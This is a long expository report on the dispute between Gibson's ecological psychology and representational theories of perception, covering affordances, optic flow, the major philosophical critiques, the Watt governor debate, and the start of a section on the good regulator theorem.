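# Affordances and Internal Representations: The Dispute over Embodied Perception and What It Means for Building Artificial Agents

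## What Gibson and the representationalists claim

Ecological psychology is a school of research on perception and action that grew out of the work of the American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979). Its adherents hold that surfaces, objects and events structure light, sound and other energy so richly that an animal can perceive its surroundings by detecting this structure, and can act without first building an inner model. Most psychologists, neuroscientists and people who build machines that see have instead assumed that the senses deliver too little information, so the perceiver has to fill the gaps from memory and inference and then act on the resulting inner description. Philosophers call this position representationalism. The dispute has run since the 1960s, and it bears on how to build robots as well as how to explain animal behavior.

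### Deciding whether to sit on a ledge

A walker who wants to rest comes upon a stone ledge about 45 centimetres high. Gibson used a similar case to introduce his main idea in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book. He wrote that a surface will serve as a seat if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and knee-high, all relative to the perceiver's body, so a seat for an adult may be something a child has to climb. If the walker can pick out that combination in the light, the ledge looks "sit-on-able", and no further step is necessary. The walker need not recognise it as a bench or a wall, or have a word for it.

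A representationalist explains the same moment as a series of stages. Light forms a flat image on each retina. The visual system finds edges in the image, works out the distance and tilt of each visible surface, and assembles the surfaces into a solid shape. It then compares the shape with shapes in memory and finds that it resembles a bench. The system infers that the object would support a sitting person only after making this match. According to Routledge's encyclopedia entry on computational models of vision, anything like Gibson's "affordances" enters computational accounts only at this late stage, where the system draws on a catalogue of object types in long-term memory.

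In both accounts the walker sits down, so no one could choose between them just by watching. They disagree about how much of the explanation lies in the light reaching the walker's eyes and how much in what happens inside the walker.

### What the light contains

Gibson's account of vision starts with the light that converges on a place in the environment, whether or not an eye is there, rather than with the image on the retina, as in textbooks. Light reflects from surface to surface and reaches any point from every direction, and its intensity in each direction depends on the surrounding surfaces. This pattern of light is the ambient optic array. William Mace, in *Approaches to Cognition*, describes it as nested units: bright sky above and textured ground below, the ledge within the ground, and the cracks and pebbles within the ledge. Gibson took the Ganzfeld, an experimental set-up that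 surrounds a person with perfectly even light, as a case of stimulation without information, because the receptors in the eye fire but there is nothing to see.

Once the walker moves, the whole array changes in an orderly way. Gibson called the change optic flow, and he first studied it during the Second World War with films from the nose of a landing aircraft. Points stream outward from one spot, the focus of expansion, which corresponds to the direction of travel. The psychologist William Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, gives the law for each point:

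β̇ = V sin β / d

Here V is the walker's speed, d the distance to the point, β the angle between the point and the direction of travel, and β̇ the rate at which that angle changes. For someone walking at 1.5 metres a second, a corner of the ledge 3 metres away and 30 degrees from the direction of travel moves across the array at about 14 degrees a second. A point in the same direction but twice as far away moves half as fast. Flow therefore contains the relative distances of everything in view, but it contains absolute distance only as a ratio to the walker's speed.

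Within the flow some relations stay fixed, and Gibson called these invariants. One of them bears on the ledge. Suppose the walker's eyes are 1.6 metres above level ground. From 3 metres away the foot of the ledge lies 28.1 degrees below the horizon and its top edge 21.0 degrees below. From 6 metres the angles are 14.9 and 10.9. Yet the height of the ledge as a fraction of eye height,

H/E = 1 − tan(angle to the top) / tan(angle to the foot),

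comes out at 0.28 both times. This is what Warren calls the horizon ratio, in the form it takes for objects lower than the eye. The unit of length is the walker's own body. A child with eyes one metre up gets 0.45 from the same ledge.

A pattern in the light *specifies* a fact about the surroundings when the two are related lawfully and one-to-one, and an animal that detects the pattern needs nothing more to perceive the fact. (Warren also allows many-to-one relations, in which several patterns specify a single property.) The pattern need not resemble what it specifies. *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* (Sedgwick, 2021) quotes Gibson as writing that optical variables do not "replicate but only specify" environmental facts.

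These laws hold within an animal's way of life and may fail outside it. The horizon ratio works because heavy things rest on the ground, and is no use to a flying bee. Warren's best example is an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which surrounds itself with a weak electric field and senses the "shadow" that an object casts on its skin. The shadow's strength depends on the object's distance, size and material, so strength alone doesn't reveal distance. But Gerhard von der Emde and colleagues found that, for most objects, the ratio of the shadow's steepest slope to its peak strength depends only on distance. The exception is a perfect metal sphere, which few of these fish will ever meet. At 3 centimetres it produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres, and the fish misjudge its distance accordingly.

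Warren generalizes this into the hypothesis that for every property of the environment an animal can perceive, some variable, however complex, specifies it. The hypothesis has guided research well, but it is hard to refute because the missing variable may always be one nobody has thought of. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn complained in 1981 that Gibson had set no limit on what may count as information.

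Gibson extended his account of perception to things out of sight. In 1969 work that Mace recounts, George Kaplan filmed a sheet of paper covered with random ink blots. Between frames he cut out a thin column, closed the gap and added new blots at the side. No single frame contained an edge, but in the running film viewers saw one surface slide behind another. To them, the surface went out of view but did not cease to exist. Gibson concluded that people perceive surfaces that are currently hidden. He went on to count all of a person's awareness of presently existing surfaces as perception, however long it takes to explore them. The film supports the first claim, but the second redefines perception and leaves open what has changed inside a walker who has explored a valley and now remembers where a ledge is.

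### Affordances

Gibson used his account of specification to argue that animals perceive affordances. He coined the noun for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A ledge affords sitting, for example, and a drop behind it affords falling off. For Gibson, an affordance does not depend on what the animal wants. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts a person only when there is a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords posting, and that need affects only whether anyone attends to it.

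His bolder claim was that the walker sees the affordance itself. If the light contains a pattern that specifies each property (flat, rigid and knee-high), then the combination is also a pattern, a "compound invariant", which the walker can detect as a unit without adding up the parts. Gibson gave no formula for any such compound, and rigidity is hard to include because a well-painted cardboard ledge looks solid until somebody leans on it. He did allow for such mistakes. For example, a person who walks into a closed glass door has picked up optical structure that normally goes with an open doorway.

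Gibson's wording left room for two readings of what an affordance is. Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and Mace proposed in 1981 that it is a disposition of an object, as solubility is a disposition of salt. Salt needs water to dissolve, and the ledge needs an animal able to sit on it. They called the animal's ability an effectivity. Thomas Stoffregen and Anthony Chemero, writing separately in 2003, took an affordance to be a relation between animal and environment that belongs to neither alone. Most experimenters have adopted the dispositional reading, which is more convenient in the laboratory. The relational reading is closer to Gibson's remark that an affordance points both ways, to the environment and to the observer. On either reading, a ratio such as ledge height to leg length expresses the fit between them, and Warren had measured such a ratio for stair climbing by 1984. Donald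 Norman brought the word into design in 1988 with a different meaning, the actions that a user *perceives* as possible.

Ecological psychologists still disagree about what counts as an affordance. In the comments on a May 2026 blog post, *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)*, the blogger argued that an opportunity for action is an affordance only if information specifies it, and gave changes in friction as an example of something that matters for action but does not show in advance. A commenter replied that such opportunities are also affordances, but ones that an animal cannot perceive directly. The commenter's usage is more useful because it lets an observer say that an agent missed an affordance.

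### Vision as the recovery of a scene

The case for representation begins with geometry, because a single image fits endlessly many scenes. If the walker stands still with one eye closed, a block half the size of the ledge, hanging in the air at half the distance, would project exactly the same outline. The block would be 22 centimetres tall and a metre and a half away, with its underside 80 centimetres off the ground. *Perceptual distortions and deceptions* (2017) calls this the inverse optics problem and traces it to George Berkeley in the eighteenth century.

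Many theorists have concluded that seeing is a kind of inference. Hermann von Helmholtz, in the nineteenth century, understood that the perceiver would then need two sorts of knowledge, about what the world is like and about how scenes give rise to images. In the modern Bayesian version,

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene),

the ledge and the floating block do equally well on the first factor, and the ledge wins on the second because blocks seldom float. Rogers (2021), in *Optic Flow*, quotes Richard Gregory's well-known statement of the starting point: people receive "tiny distorted upside-down images" and yet see solid objects in space.

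David Marr, who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, turned this tradition into a research programme. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) defines vision as a process that produces from images a description of the world that is useful to the viewer and free of irrelevant clutter. A representation, for Marr, is a formal system for making certain information explicit. Decimal 37 and binary 100101 describe the same number, but powers of ten are easier to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, so the choice of representation affects what a system can do easily. His scheme for vision starts with a sketch of the intensity changes in the image, then represents the depth and tilt of visible surfaces relative to the viewer, and ends with a model of solid shapes in coordinates fixed to the objects. He also insisted on separating what a system computes, and why, from the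 procedure it uses and from the hardware that runs it.

Marr thought that Gibson had come nearer than anyone else in the study of perception to the right account of what perception does and why, but had failed to explain the procedure. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr quotes Gibson's assertion that rigidity is specified in the optic array and replies, "Yes, to be sure, but how?" Early researchers in machine vision had found that important edges in a scene often leave no usable trace in the brightness of the image. Gibson had written of the nervous system "resonating" to invariants, which does not help anyone trying to build a system that detects them. The criticism is sound, but it establishes only that detection takes a lot of processing, not that the processing has to involve a description of the scene.

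Ecological psychologists answer that the ambiguity comes from treating the input as a static image. In *Direct Perception*, Michaels and Carello (1981) point out that nobody can tell from one photograph of a moving car whether it is going forwards or backwards, but two photographs in a known order are enough. Similarly, the walker can distinguish the floating block from the ledge after a single step, since by the law of flow the block's corners move twice as fast as the ledge's would, and the block slides across the ground behind it. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2022), a mathematical treatment of Gibson's optics, supports the general point, since the arrays at all points of observation together contain complete information for dividing the surroundings into persisting objects.

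The remaining assumption, if it is one, is about floating blocks. Warren concedes that a theorist could write "things rest on the ground" as a Bayesian prior, and that specification would then amount to a probability close to 1. But he denies that the walker has to believe it. It is a fact of nature, and a visual system can become tuned to the patterns that result from it, much as a fish can swim without knowing hydrodynamics. So the two sides could write the same equations and still disagree about whether any part of them describes something in the walker's head.

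### Inner state, representation and world model

Tuning is something inside the walker, and ecological psychologists do not deny it. Mace says that the processes behind the pickup of information may be complex. Showing that an agent has *something* inside is therefore not enough to refute Gibson, and the argument needs more precise terms.

An inner state, in the widest sense, is anything within an agent that affects what it does next. An internal representation is an inner state that stands for something, guides behaviour because it stands for that thing, and can be inaccurate. In debates about perception, it usually stands for the present scene. A world model is a representation that predicts how the scene will change, especially after the agent's own actions.

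A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, its behaviour depends on which threshold the temperature crossed last, and an internal switch stores that one bit. The thermostat has an inner state, but nothing in it describes the room. Some philosophers would say that the thermostat's sensor represents the temperature, but if the term is used that broadly, almost any device with a sensor has representations and there is little left to argue about.

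A cleaning robot might have a floor plan, ceiling beacons that fix its position, and a rule to turn left wherever the plan shows an obstacle ahead. If somebody removes a wardrobe, the plan becomes wrong and the robot still turns to avoid the wardrobe. The robot has a representation of the present scene, but it cannot work out what would happen if it pushed a chair, because its rule leads directly from the plan to a movement.

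A chess planner has a world model because it stores the current position and also computes the position that would follow each legal move, the possible replies, and its own answers to those replies. If the program instead used only a rule that converts the current position into a move, it would still represent the board but would no longer predict anything.

Animals are harder to classify. In Marr's account of how houseflies steer, a change in what the fly sees alters the torque of its flight within 21 milliseconds. The circuit uses little more than the direction of a small target in the visual field and how fast that direction changes. It is tuned to intercept another fly a few inches away, and fails if the target is an elephant 100 yards off. Marr calls these quantities a representation, but thinks it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of the world around it.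 Gibson's followers would say that the fly detects information. This disagreement is largely about terminology. It becomes substantive when an animal returns to an object it cannot see, which *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* (2016) treats as evidence that animals plan with representations, though the form of these is not yet clear.

### Control and embodiment

Researchers on movement draw a related contrast. Under online control, current sensory information guides the agent throughout. For example, the walker reaches the ledge by keeping the focus of expansion on it. Under model-based control, an internal estimate or prediction guides the agent, so the walker could take a few more steps with closed eyes. Huaiyong Zhao and Warren add hybrids of the two, and *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* (2019) adopts their classification. Model-based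 control includes estimating where the ledge is now as well as forecasting what the next step will bring, so evidence for it may show only that the agent represents the scene. Online control excludes prediction but is compatible with internal state.

Fast reaching is the test case for this dispute. Because nerve signals take time, many researchers infer that the brain must run a forward model, a narrow world model that predicts the sensory results of a movement command. Bingham (2021) disputes this inference in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, using control models that rely on information about time instead of distance and remain stable despite the delays.

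Gibson's work is also one source of embodied cognition, a family of views on which an agent's body and movements do some of what older theories assigned to the brain alone. In the ledge example, eye height serves as the unit of length, and a single step forward lets the agent tell the ledge from the floating block. Adherents agree on this role for the body but disagree about representation. Chemero is among those who would do without it. According to a commenter on *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)*, he argues that anyone who understands the dynamics of agent and surroundings can label almost any part of them "the representation" but gains no insight by doing so. Rodney Brooks took a similar approach to building robots. Supporters of active inference, a theory on which organisms act to keep their sensations in line with their predictions, also reject the old sequence of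 raw data, encoding, percept and command. *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* (2018) says this sequence is ready to be retired. On most versions of the theory, though, the predictions come from an internal model.

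## Is perception direct? The philosophical arguments

Gibson's 1979 book drew two long attacks within two years, and philosophers still argue largely in the terms those attacks set. In both, critics asked what Gibson meant to exclude by calling perception "direct". He plainly did not mean that nothing happens between the ledge and the walker's decision to sit, since light has to reach the walker's eyes and the nervous system has to respond to it.

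### The charge of triviality

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, began with shoes:

1. Gibson holds that to perceive a thing is to pick up an invariant property that goes with it.
2. If nothing limits what may count as an invariant, every recognisable kind of thing has one. All shoes, and only shoes, have the property of being a shoe.
3. "People perceive shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe" would then pass as an explanation. So would the statement that the art historian Bernard Berenson recognised genuine Leonardos by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.
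4. Neither statement explains anything, so Gibson needs a limit on what an animal can pick up.

Noam Chomsky had made much the same complaint in 1959 about the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that properties of objects control what people say about them. Chomsky objected that whatever a person says in front of a painting, a theorist can always name some property that prompted it. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered several ways Gibson could limit which properties are picked up. He could restrict pickup to "ecological" properties, but he seemed to explain those as the ones that animals like us can perceive, which is circular. He could instead restrict it to properties that figure in laws about light. That would rule out the property of being painted by Leonardo, but it would also rule out most affordances, because edible things, for example, have no common way of reflecting light.

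Turvey, Shaw, Reed and Mace replied in the same journal that year. They agreed that the theory needed a limit and proposed one. An animal can perceive a property only if, within its niche, a law ties that property to a pattern of energy unique to it. The property must also be present, the pattern must be available, and the animal must detect the pattern. Being a shoe and being a Leonardo are properties that fail this test, so on their account Berenson judged, rather than perceived, who had painted the picture. They accepted inference as a part of mental life and wanted only to keep it separate from perception.

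To show that affordances could pass the test, they described the marsh periwinkle, a snail that finds plant stems by sight and climbs them just ahead of the rising tide. They argued that a stem's climbability is lawfully related to some visible property, which they guessed to be an upright, opaque surface of at least a certain height and within a certain range of widths. That property is in turn lawfully related to a pattern in the light, so the pattern specifies climbability. To justify calling these relations lawful, they borrowed the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that a law connects properties rather than collections of things. It is a law of nature that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If diamonds were the only things anyone mined from kimberlite rock, it would also be true that everything mined from kimberlite had that index, but it would not be a law.

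The first link is the weak one, because an upright, opaque surface could easily be too slippery for a snail to climb. Turvey and his colleagues answer that a law applies only where its properties occur, and that a niche is a world restricted in this way. But a theorist who may redraw the niche after every exception can call any reliable correlation a law, and the account is again open to the charge of triviality. Restricting laws to a niche works much better for optic flow and the horizon ratio, where geometry fixes the relation and we can say in advance when it will hold. The claim that light specifies a property can be tested and found false in such cases, whereas for edibility it is hard to say what would count as failure.

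### From the light to the ledge

Fodor and Pylyshyn had a second argument, which would apply even to the horizon ratio.

1. A hologram can deliver the light from a scene without the scene, and people then see surfaces that are not there. In a dark room the surfaces are there without the light, and people see nothing.
2. The visual system therefore responds to properties of the light, and to the layout of surfaces only by way of them.
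3. When Gibson says that light contains information about the layout, he means that the two are correlated. A receptor can respond to light, but it cannot respond to the fact that light is correlated with something else.
4. An animal may thus detect an informative pattern without taking it to be about anything. A bird that flies into a window may receive the same light as a person who sees the glass.
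5. Some process has to lead from the light to the layout, and the only candidate is an inference that draws on knowledge of the correlation.

Turvey and his colleagues rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that perceiving ends in a belief, such as the belief that this is a window. For Gibson's followers, it ends in an adjustment of what the animal is doing. Their theory sets out to explain only how a snail detects the right pattern and starts to climb. It includes no further state, "this is climbable", for the snail to infer. They also argued that appealing to inference leads to a regress, which they called a loan on intelligence that science could never repay. To infer that a stem is climbable, a snail would first need a way to represent climbability. Inference could supply that only through an earlier inference, which would raise the same problem.

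The counter-attack proves little, because natural selection could build an assumption into a snail as easily as it could tune a detector. Fodor and Pylyshyn also concede the main point behind it, that every theory has to allow that an animal picks up something without inference, because inferences need premises. They admit that their own side has trouble saying what a basic detector is. The usual definition, a device that converts one form of energy into another, is too broad, because it would make Berenson as a whole a detector of Leonardos.

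The first four steps of their argument are sound, at least as a description of causes, and Gibson could accept them. The last step does not follow because, as Warren says of Bayesian priors, a visual system can become tuned to a regularity without containing a statement of it. The housefly's steering circuit may be an example. But perception can also produce beliefs, and a theory of detectors linked to movements does not explain how beliefs are used. Berenson could use his opinion of a painting to decide what it was worth, whom to tell and which other attributions to doubt. Experiments would have to determine how much of human vision is like the fly's and how much is like Berenson's, and neither side had settled this in 1981.

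### Whether the process has parts

The other attack came from computer vision. Ullman (1980), in *Against Direct Perception*, set Gibson's theory against the view that mental processes are computations over internal representations, and raised objections that were mainly theoretical. The central one concerns decomposition:

1. To call the link between a stimulus and a percept direct is to say that psychology cannot usefully break it down any further. Whatever lies between them is a matter for physiology.
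2. Seeing the shape of a moving object does break down usefully. A flat, changing pattern goes in and a solid shape comes out, and a theorist can say which points the system must match from one moment to the next and what it must assume about the object.
3. Such perception is therefore not direct.

Ullman had worked this example out in detail, proving that three views of four points not lying in one plane are enough to fix the points' arrangement, apart from a mirror reflection, if the object is rigid and far enough away that perspective does not matter. Experiments on masking also suggested that vision has stages. If a patch of random speckle follows a briefly flashed letter, people cannot report the letter, and the interference seems to happen early, probably in the retina. A shape that surrounds the letter's position without overlapping it can have the same effect at a later stage. A second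 mask can then cancel the first, making the letter visible again.

Mace objected that Gibson had never held the theory under attack. Gibson did analyze perceiving into nested adjustments of the body, head, eyes and pupils. By "direct" perception he meant looking at Niagara Falls itself, as opposed to a picture of it. In his view, a visitor sees the falls without any retinal, neural or mental picture in between.

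Gibson described the nervous system as resonating, which suggests something like a radio tuned to one station. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this "whistling in the dark." The Swedish psychologist Sverker Runeson had already offered a better comparison in 1977, the polar planimeter, which measures areas on maps using a jointed arm with a small wheel. As the user traces the outline of a lake, for example, the wheel partly rolls and partly skids, so that its net rotation is proportional to the lake's area. A mathematician can prove why this works, even though no part of the instrument measures a length or a width or multiplies anything.

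So Ullman is right that pickup has an inner structure worth studying, and it was a mistake to use the word "direct" to discourage that study. But he has not shown that the structure consists of inferences, because a mechanism can have stages without any of them serving as a premise. *Gibson and Gestalt*, an essay on Gibson and the Gestalt psychologists, separates the question of whether a person's experience represents the surroundings from the question of whether the underlying processes do. It adds that resonance is a constructive process even on Gibson's own terms. A theorist could consistently hold that the walker sees the ledge itself rather than an image of it, and that the walker's visual cortex is full of representations.

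### Illusion and error

Philosophers have long used illusions against the idea that people see the world directly. The traditional argument goes like this:

1. A straight stick half in water looks bent.
2. When something looks bent to a person, that person is aware of something that is bent.
3. The stick is not bent, so the person is aware of something else, such as a mental image.
4. Seeing a stick that really is bent can be exactly like this, so in that case too the person is directly aware only of an image.

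Favela and Chemero reject the second step. They point out that water bends light, so a partly submerged stick should look bent to anyone with healthy human eyes. Everyone there sees the same thing, and anyone can investigate further by pulling the stick out. A gannet, a seabird whose eyes compensate for refraction, would not be fooled. They contrast this with hallucination, which is private and unpredictable and comes from a malfunction in the perceiver. They want philosophers to stop describing perception as "veridical" or "illusory" because, they argue, an animal in contact with its surroundings has no inner picture that could match or fail to match them.

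Fodor and Pylyshyn raise a harder version of the problem. Suppose someone takes a poisonous mushroom to be edible. If "directly perceive" applies only to what is really so, this person did not directly perceive that the mushroom was edible, and some other process must explain the mistake. Yet it is hard to believe that correct and mistaken judgments about mushrooms come from different mechanisms. If "directly perceive" can apply to mistakes as well, Gibson's followers have to explain what goes wrong in them. The traditional theory already explains the mistake as a faulty inference from the mushroom's appearance.

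Turvey and his colleagues made the radical claim that perceiving either happens or does not happen and is never right or wrong. In one of their examples, the biologist Adrianus Kalmijn buried electrodes in sand and passed a current between them that imitated the electric field of a hidden flatfish. Sharks dug at the spot and gave up when they found no fish. They also cited *Trichogramma*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs inside the eggs of other insects and will try to pierce droplets of mercury of about the right size. Seedlings of the vine *Monstera gigantea* grow towards the darkest part of the horizon, which in a forest is usually the nearest tree, and will grow into a dark box placed beside them. Turvey and his colleagues argued that each animal or plant responded as it should have, and that ignoring the pattern would have been the wrong response.

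This gives up too much. The vine in the box cannot photosynthesise properly, and a theory of how vines find trees should account for the box having misled it. Gibson wrote that an account of perceiving has to cover the facts of error. A more moderate ecological answer fits the same cases without giving up the idea of error. The shark correctly detected an electric pattern that in the sea nearly always comes from food, but this time the pattern had another source, so the digging failed. On this account, the error lies in the relation between the pattern and the world, and doesn't require a false description inside the shark. Being open to deception therefore doesn't prove that an organism makes inferences. The seedling is the clearest example, since it was misled but few people would credit it with inferences.

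People can learn to correct for an illusion. To a person looking almost straight down into water, a fish 40 centimetres below the surface appears to be about 30 centimetres down. Novices trying to spear it tend to strike too high, and with practice they aim lower. The light is the same before and after practice, so something inside them has changed. It could be a belief about water or just an adjustment to the arm movement, and the illusion alone doesn't show which.

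A more recent challenge to Gibson's theory comes from evolutionary simulations, in which perceptual systems that preserved some of the structure of the environment regularly lost to systems that tracked only the payoff for the organism. *Interface Theory Vs Gibson*, which defends the ecological approach, reports that the researchers who ran the simulations concluded that perception is a useful fiction, and that "objects" and "events" are part of it. Gibson's theory may survive this challenge, because he never said that animals perceive the world as physics describes it, and an organism that tracks payoffs may be perceiving affordances accurately.

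### The Watt governor

By the 1990s the argument had moved from perception to cognition in general. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared the mind to the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s. The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two hinged arms hang with a heavy ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outwards and upwards. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the valve that admits steam, and the engine slows. When it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again. With θ for the angle of the arms from the vertical, the motion obeys

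d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. If the speed holds steady and the arms have risen, they settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 30 centimetres long settle at 48 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute, and at 59 degrees when it makes 76.

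An engineer could also do the job with a computer that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. Van Gelder's argument was that Watt's device works on a different principle:

1. An inner state is a representation only if the system makes more sense when one treats that state as standing in for something.
2. The equation, with another for the engine, explains all that the governor does. Angle and speed continuously influence each other, and after a sudden change of load the angle does not even match the speed until the arms settle.
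3. The governor therefore controls the engine without representing its speed.
4. Cognition may be more like the governor than like the computer.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed. The speed affects the valve only through the arms, and an engineer explaining why the arms are there would say that they register the speed. Bechtel has the better case under this report's definition of representation, because the angle is an inner state that normally goes with the speed, controls the valve for that reason, and can be wrong. If somebody props the arms up while the engine is running slowly, for example, the valve closes and the engine slows even more.

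It is a small victory, though. The angle tracks a single quantity, only in the present, and only while the spindle is connected to the engine. Some ecological psychologists have even accepted Bechtel's criteria and applied them to light. The pattern that specifies a ledge also stands in for something, and the walker also makes use of it, so by those criteria the optic array contains representations and the head may not need any. Van Gelder's last step, moreover, does not depend on the word. It depends on whether devices in constant contact with what they control could do everything that minds do. (Whether every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates is a separate question, on which there are mathematical theorems.)

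### Problems that seem to need representation

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already doubted this in 1994, in a paper that introduced the phrase "representation-hungry" for certain kinds of problem. They argued roughly as follows:

1. The favourite examples of cognition without representation, such as simple robots that follow walls, involve constant physical contact between the agent and whatever it responds to.
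2. People also respond to what is absent, such as keys left at home, and to what is merely possible, such as the consequences of selling a house. And they respond to abstract properties, as when someone picks out all the valuable objects in a room, although a stamp, a watch and a cheque have no physical feature in common.
3. In these cases no simple signal from the thing itself can guide behaviour, so an inner state has to do the guiding in its place.
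4. Success without representations on tasks of the first sort is therefore no reason to expect it on tasks of the second.

Ecological psychologists can reply that many possibilities need no internal representation because they are present as affordances, which Turvey and his colleagues insist are as real as any other property. They give the example of South African limpets, which attack a small predatory snail but flee from a larger starfish, while larger limpets attack both. Whether a predator is attackable depends on its body and the limpet's, both of which are present, so the limpet need not imagine the fight to detect that it can attack. This account works for the next action, but it does not obviously work for selling a house, where each consequence depends on the one before.

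The best-known ecological proposal about absent things is Gibson's own. Mace set out to review the extensions into cognition that Gibson himself had suggested, separately from later attempts to apply his work to memory and imagery. Gibson proposed that a perceptual system that has become sensitive to certain invariants can keep operating after the stimulation stops, and that remembering and imagining are cases of this. The proposal is attractive, but accepting it means granting most of what Clark and Toribio wanted. Suppose the walker's visual system, operating in the dark, leads the walker back towards the ledge, but somebody has since demolished it. The inner state that guided the walker then represented the ledge as still being there, which was false.

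A defender of direct perception could avoid this conclusion only by showing that the walker relied on something less than a record of where the ledge is, such as a habit of turning left at the gate. A habit is an inner state, but it does not represent the ledge. It also fails when the gate is locked, and a walker who then finds another way round has more than a habit. Even so, the argument shows at most that the walker has a record of where the ledge is, which does not amount to a world model.

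### Positions between the poles

Chemero's *radical embodied cognitive science*, the title of his 2009 book, is the position closest to Gibson's. It combines ecological psychology with mathematical models of the kind van Gelder admired, and uses them to describe how an animal and its surroundings change over time as a single system. Its explanations do not use representations. Favela and Chemero support this approach with the earthworms that Darwin studied for years. A worm plugs its burrow with leaves, and it would be far-fetched to suppose that it forms an image of a leaf, looks up how flexible leaves are and infers that this one would make a good plug. The argument is persuasive for worms, but Favela and Chemero extend it to people on the ground that evolution is continuous. Evolution also produced creatures that plan for events after their own deaths, and its continuity does not show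 where representation began.

Clark's own proposal was the *action-oriented representation*, an inner state that both describes the situation and prescribes a response. The walker's brain would register something like "seat, two steps ahead, turn and lower yourself", rather than storing the ledge's shape in neutral coordinates, as Marr's scheme requires. This keeps Gibson's view of what animals perceive but not his view of how they perceive it. The proposal also predicts that a state with the action built in should be of little use for a different purpose, such as telling a friend how wide the ledge is.

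The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks the two traditions need not compete. He defines computation broadly, as the processing of variables according to a rule that does not depend on the physical medium. Neural computation so defined need not resemble a digital program, and it can rely on the body and on information in the light. Ecological psychologists would then identify which patterns matter, and neuroscientists would explain how neurons respond to them. *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* (2018) makes a related suggestion and replaces the governor with the MONIAC, a machine built in 1949 that simulated the British economy with coloured water running between tanks. Like the governor, the MONIAC is a physical system that changes continuously, but nobody can understand what it does without knowing that the water stands for money. The paper argues that a full explanation of embodied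 cognition likewise requires identifying representations as well as building models. Ecological psychologists could fairly reply that an economist decided what the water stood for, and that nobody has done the same for the brain.

Predictive processing, the broader theory to which active inference belongs, starts from Helmholtz's ideas, but some versions come close to Gibson's. When a prediction of sensory input fails, the brain may revise the prediction or act to make it come true. Jakob Hohwy reads this as inference by a brain shut off from the world, whereas Clark sees it as a way of keeping an active body in touch with its surroundings. Jelle Bruineberg, Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein go further. Their *ecological-enactive* approach keeps much of the mathematics but denies that the brain is testing hypotheses. They reinterpret the organism's model as the fit between a skilled body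 and its niche, which leaves the organism ready to respond to whichever affordances matter at the moment. Whether this is a different theory or a different description of the same one depends on whether the organism's states can persist, and mislead it, when it is cut off from what they are about.

### What would count as a counterexample

Parts of this dispute are verbal, in the sense that no possible observation would count against either side. If every process between the retina and a percept counts as inference, no discovery about vision could count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, since there will always be such a process. The view of Gibson's followers is equally untestable if every change inside an animal counts as attunement. With terms this broad, the dispute over whether the marsh periwinkle represents its stem is no more substantial than the one over Marr's housefly.

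Ecological psychologists' claim that perception is direct would be in doubt if an animal reliably judged a property that no pattern available to it specified. Experimenters can look for such cases by building displays in which each candidate pattern indicates a different answer, although a defender can always propose another pattern, as with Warren's hypothesis. The claim that explanations of behaviour never need representations is easier to test. Evidence would count against it if researchers altered an agent's inner state and the agent then headed for the wrong location by whatever route was open.

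Representationalists should accept that the same kind of test could refute their view. Suppose an agent reaches a goal it cannot sense, using new routes. This would be a counterexample if nothing inside the agent varied with the goal's position, or if tampering with the states that did vary only made the agent clumsy and did not send it somewhere else. The test requires a target that the agent cannot currently sense, so it cannot be run on a snail that is already touching its stem. Experiments with hidden targets are therefore better evidence in this dispute than any number of illusions.

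## Must a capable agent contain a model? The mathematical results

Van Gelder offered Watt's governor as a device that controls an engine without representing it. But twenty-five years earlier, in cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) had presented a proof that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. Others have since proved several theorems of this kind, each with its own definitions of "capable" and "model". Under one of these definitions, even a doorstop has a model of its surroundings, so the definitions need close attention.

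### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system takes various states with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds to each state with an action, and state and action together determine an outcome. The less the outcome varies, the better the regulator. They measure the variation by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

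Suppose the regulator is an automatic vent in a greenhouse, and that half the days are cold and half are hot. The plants stay warm if the vent shuts on a cold day or opens on a hot one, freeze if it opens on a cold day, and bake if it shuts on a hot one. A vent that opens or shuts at random keeps them warm half the time, freezes them a quarter of the time and bakes them a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 1.5 bits. A vent that shuts on every cold day and opens on every hot one always keeps them warm, so the entropy is zero.

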